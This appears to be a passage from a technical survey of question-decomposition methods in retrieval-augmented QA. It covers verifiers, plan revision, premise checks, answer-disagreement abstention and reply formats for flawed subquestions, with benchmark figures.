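Kim and colleagues' Hi-Q includes a verifier that is instructed to recombine the two parts of each split and check whether the result is equivalent to the original and keeps every required condition. If the result fails either check, the verifier writes a corrected split.

This round trip suits misframed subquestions because it needs no facts about the world. In the Montgomerie case from Cai and colleagues, the small model's two subquestions, put back together, ask for Hugh's maternal grandparents, while the user wanted his paternal grandmother. A verifier could detect the difference without anyone's name. It could also detect that a subquestion had left out "in 1954" or added "American".

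Checking that the subquestions recombine into the user's question would not catch a false premise in that question. "In which US state is the company that manufactured Lost Gravity based?" splits into "Which company manufactured the coaster?" and "Which US state is that company in?" These recombine into the original question, but the company is German. The verifier may also misread the original question in the same way as the decomposer.

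Removing the verifier lowered Hi-Q's score on MuSiQue only slightly, but the check needs only one call per split and runs before the system has done any searches on the wrong person.

### Revising the plan after a failed check

Some faults in a plan appear only when the system tries to carry it out. *ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) revises its plan when the final answer fails a check. One model call checks whether the retrieved passages support the final answer. If they don't, another call uses the full record of subquestions, passages and answers to identify the most likely source of the error and write instructions for a better split. The decomposer then starts again with these instructions, and the system repeats the process up to three times.

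With GPT-4o-mini on 200 MuSiQue questions, allowing up to three revisions raised the share of outputs containing the reference answer from 34.0% to 37.5%, and the share accepted by a language-model judge from 37.5% to 41.5%. These gains amount to seven and eight more correct answers, respectively. Some of them may have come from the extra attempts rather than the diagnosis, because a second run can succeed by chance.

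In the same study, splitting questions into subquestions mattered far more. Adding this step to a version of the system without any of the special modules raised the judged score from 19.5% to 36.0%.

The revision starts only if the verifier rejects the final answer. A false premise may well lead to a rejection, since the passages will not support any direct answer. A misframed chain is more likely to end in an answer with good support for every step. The verifier would then have to detect that the passages trace the wrong side of the family, which the last call in the Montgomerie run failed to do.

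*D2F-ReAG* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) revises its subquestions as it answers them. The system first tries to answer the whole question from three retrieved passages. A language-model judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 10, and the system splits the question only if the score is 7 or lower. It then works through the subquestions in order. When the reasoning for one of them scores above 7, the system uses it to rewrite the later subquestions and, if it seems relevant, to update the reasoning about the whole question. The system stops once the reasoning about the whole question scores above 7.

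This avoids unnecessary splits, and the rewriting can supply names that would be missing from subquestions written in advance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system answered 70.3% of questions correctly, against 68.9% for the next best method. On MuSiQue, it scored 32.2% against 31.0%, and on HotpotQA it came second. Li and colleagues report their best scores across runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

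Judging by the averages for 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system answered about two thirds of the questions without splitting them. It got 71.9% of these right, using about 2,300 tokens (pieces of text of roughly word length) on each. It got 67.3% of the split questions right, using about 13,300 tokens on each. The split questions were presumably harder, so the difference does not show that splitting lowered accuracy.

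Their worked example shows the limits of scoring the reasoning. The question was which of two films, *45 Calibre Echo* or *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, had the director who died later. The first subquestions were who directed each film and when that director died. After finding the directors, the system rewrote the subquestions as "When did Bruce M. Mitchell die?" and "When did Yvan Chiffre die?" The new wording was better, but the system then accepted 19 February 1988 as the date of Mitchell's death, while a passage that a competing system retrieved for the same question gives 26 September 1952. The final answer was still correct because the error didn't change the order of the dates.

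### When criticism does not change the plan

A review helps only if the decomposer uses it. Patil, Ramesh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Dual-Track CoT*, tested this on 50 school arithmetic problems with two fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the decomposer and the other as the evaluator. The decomposer wrote one solution step at a time, and the evaluator scored each step from 0 to 3 and added a short hint. Any step that scored 0 or 1 went back to the decomposer with the hint, for a limited number of retries.

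In one problem, the decomposer calculated the distance between two stops from the wrong numbers, then fixed the error by copying the right calculation from the hint. In another, the hint included a correct note that the calculation had left out 23 Post-it notes, but no new equation. The decomposer repeated the same formula over several retries, until the evaluator relaxed its score and accepted it. In a few other problems, the decomposer only reworded the step that the evaluator had criticised.

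The evaluator sometimes marked down correct steps, but more often it approved steps that answered the wrong question. In one problem, the decomposer worked out two profits correctly and then subtracted one from the other, although the problem asked for the total. The evaluator accepted the subtraction. The decomposer's error is close to misframing, since it correctly calculated a quantity the problem didn't ask for.

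With the evaluator, the system solved 36 of the 50 problems. The decomposer alone solved 34, and the original model with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved 39. Differences this small could be due to chance. The model was also small, and its steps were calculations rather than subquestions for separate nodes, so newer models may respond to criticism much more reliably. Still, the Post-it case is a reason to test whether a plan changes after a review.

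### Checking premises before answering

A premise check at the node tests what a subquestion takes for granted before the node answers it. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, describe a full procedure:

1. A model lists the question's assumptions as separate statements, 4.7 of them on average.
2. A search collects up to ten relevant sentences from Wikipedia.
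3. A model labels each assumption true or false.
4. The program accepts the question only if every assumption is true.

For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", the list includes the statements that the fault is a geological feature, that it can erupt, and that it erupted at a known time. The first is true and the other two are false. These labels identify the assumptions that the decomposer needs to change, which the message "this question has a false premise" would not do on its own.

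The table gives the results for GPT-4o. (QA)² contains real search queries, half of them with false assumptions, and FalseQA contains questions that people made up. The figures for these two are accuracies, while those for CREPE are F1 scores, which here measure how well the labels match the annotators'.

| Method | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole question, no evidence | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
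| Judge the whole question, with evidence | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| Judge each assumption, with evidence | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |

Retrieved evidence accounts for most of the improvement. Judging the assumptions separately raised scores slightly on two collections and lowered the score on (QA)². Its main advantage is that it identifies the false assumption. Wang and Blanco checked the labels for individual assumptions by hand on 300 questions that the system had correctly flagged, and found F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88.

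The fourth step makes the check strict because false alarms add up across a question's assumptions. If errors were independent, the model would have to accept about 97.8% of true assumptions for 90% of sound questions to pass, far more than Gemini 3 Flash accepted even on simple facts. Wang and Blanco's system also had a problem with false alarms. Half of the questions in FalseQA are sound, but wrongly rejecting them accounted for 87.5% of the system's errors.

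### The cost of weak premise checks

Wang and colleagues measured how such checks affect the answers users receive. They compared direct answering with several methods that look for false presuppositions, using five model families and four question collections. A language-model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, where a high score meant that the answer corrected a false presupposition or, if the question was sound, raised no needless objection.

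In nearly every setting, the methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. To estimate the overall effect, the researchers weighted the two average scores, F for false-premise questions and T for sound ones, by how common the two kinds were in their sample of real conversations:

0.13 F + 0.87 T.

Direct answering had the best weighted score, though it rarely corrected a false premise. First asking the model whether the question contains false assumptions had the worst score on all four collections. With these weights, a check that raises F by 2 points is worthwhile only if it lowers T by less than 0.3 points.

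Replacing the checker did not solve the problem. MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, accepted less than half of the true presuppositions about simple facts, and a medical model accepted at most a third of those about cancer. The amount of evidence mattered more for small models. Llama 3 8B accepted 23% of the true presuppositions about simple facts with no passages, 44% with four relevant passages, and 13% with all the available ones. A small node should therefore probably check a premise against a few well-chosen passages rather than everything the search returns.

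The weighted score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which may not be right for a pipeline. A user who asks a sound question and receives a lecture on its assumptions has got a bad answer. A decomposer that receives a mistaken objection can ask again, at the cost of another call. An accepted false premise, on the other hand, can ruin everything that follows. Let p be the share of subquestions with a false premise, d the share of these that the check catches and the node would otherwise have accepted, and f the share of sound subquestions that the check rejects. If a missed false premise costs M and a false alarm costs A, the check is worthwhile when

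p · d · M > (1 − p) · f · A.

If a check performed at Gemini's rates for simple facts with web search (d = 0.937 and f = 0.237), its value to a node that would otherwise accept every false premise would depend on how common those premises are. If 5% of subquestions contained one, a missed premise would have to do nearly five times as much harm as a false alarm for the check to be worthwhile. At 13%, it would have to do about 1.7 times as much. Nobody has measured how often subquestions contain false premises, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality. The calculation still suggests that a check should lead to a second look at the subquestion rather than an immediate refusal.

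No premise check of this kind can detect misframing. "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's mother?" assumes that Hugh had a mother, and he did.

### Abstaining when two answers disagree

A system's last chance to catch a flaw is after it has an answer. Madhwal and colleagues propose asking the model the original question twice, once directly and once through a list of subquestions. A language-model judge then compares the two final answers. If they mean the same thing, the system returns the direct answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". The method needs no search tool or extra training.

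They tested how well it detected wrong direct answers. F1 here combines precision (the share of abstentions where the direct answer was wrong) with recall (the share of wrong direct answers that led to an abstention). For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, F1 was 0.66 when the model worked through the subquestions in one call and 0.64 when it answered them one at a time. Asking the model "Are you sure?" about its direct answer scored 0.38.

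The published rates for the one-call version make it possible to estimate what this meant for the 282 questions.

| | Direct answer wrong | Direct answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers disagree, so the system abstains | about 75 | about 24 |
| Answers agree, so the system answers | about 55 | about 128 |

Among the questions it still answered, accuracy rose from 54% to about 70%, but the system also withheld 24 correct answers.

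The F1 score makes the method look better than it is. Because GPT-5.1 got 46% of these questions wrong, a system that always abstained would have an F1 of 0.63, almost as high as the method's 0.66. The AUROC is a fairer measure, since always abstaining would score 0.5. It was 0.72 for disagreement and 0.61 for "Are you sure?", so disagreement does help identify wrong answers.

Comparing the two answers can't reveal an error that both methods repeat. On CRAG, another of the six collections, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking "Are you sure?" scored 0.66, against 0.53 for comparing the answers. Abstaining when either test failed raised F1 to 0.75. Comparing the answers also used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, while "Are you sure?" used 1.3 times as many.

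All these tests used gold decompositions, so none of the disagreements came from a flawed subquestion. The method would plausibly expose flawed subquestions, but this is an inference. If a model misframes a chain and arrives at Helenor Hay, a direct answer of Margaret Montgomerie would show that at least one answer was wrong, but not which.

Flawed subquestions would also cause more needless abstentions. In the audit, 14% of generated decompositions were invalid. If that rate applied here and every invalid decomposition led to a different final answer, the system would withhold about 18 of the 128 correct answers it now returns. GPT-5.1 would probably write better decompositions than the older model in the audit, so the actual number withheld should be smaller.

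The method suits models that can answer many of the questions directly. In a search system, the direct answer may be too unreliable to compare against. Without search, for example, Qwen3-32B matched the reference answer on fewer than one in five of Cai and colleagues' questions. Most disagreements would then arise because the model lacked the facts to answer directly, whether or not the subquestions were sound.

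### What a node needs to send a subquestion back

Abstaining protects the user from a wrong answer but does not repair the subquestion. To allow a repair, the node has to report the flaw in a form that the decomposer can use. *PRISMA* (2026) provides part of such a format. Before its system answers a subquestion, an inspector call reads the subquestion and the retrieved documents and identifies the stage at fault. It checks the subquestion first and may reject it because it has a wrong entity, a wrong constraint, or a placeholder with no answer to fill it, or because it cannot help answer the original question. It then checks whether the search failed.

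The inspector's instructions also limit false alarms. It may blame the subquestion only when the problem is clear, and it must judge from the documents alone. A false premise that the documents don't contradict would therefore pass, but the inspector would not be allowed to reject a premise merely because it could not confirm it, as Wang and colleagues found their fact-checkers tended to do.

If the reply to a flawed subquestion is only a label such as "Unknown", the decomposer has to infer what was wrong. A more useful format would use separate labels for the different problems that "Unknown" covers, add one for misframed subquestions, and allow the reply to include a correction and its source.

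| Reply | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | No page names the manufacturer | Search again with other words |
| Unclear | "He" has no referent | Add the person's name |
| False premise | The manufacturer is Mack Rides, a German company | Remove "American" and review the later subquestions |
| Wrong question | The user asked about the father's side | Replace the subquestion |

A separate reviewer that sees the original question could give the last reply, which an isolated node can't give. This would keep most of the protection of isolation, because the node would still receive only its subquestion.

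The decomposer then has to act on the reply. *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, gives its decomposer the earlier plans and the reasons they failed. Another model call is used to choose between a new proof under the same plan, a revision of the plan, and a new plan, with a limit on the number of attempts at each level. For question answering, the equivalents would be a new search, a reworded subquestion and a new decomposition. The choice matters for the Montgomerie question, where rewording "Who were Anne Livingstone's parents?" would not help because the mistake was in the subquestion before it.

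A program can also enforce some of this without relying on the decomposer's judgement. Patil and colleagues stored a simplified form of each rejected calculation and blocked close repeats, which improved results by at most one problem in 50. A pipeline could do the same with rejected subquestions. Their system accepted a step once its retries had run out, however poor the step was. A pipeline would be safer if it passed the unresolved objection to the final call, so that the answer could include the fact that Lost Gravity's manufacturer is not an American company.
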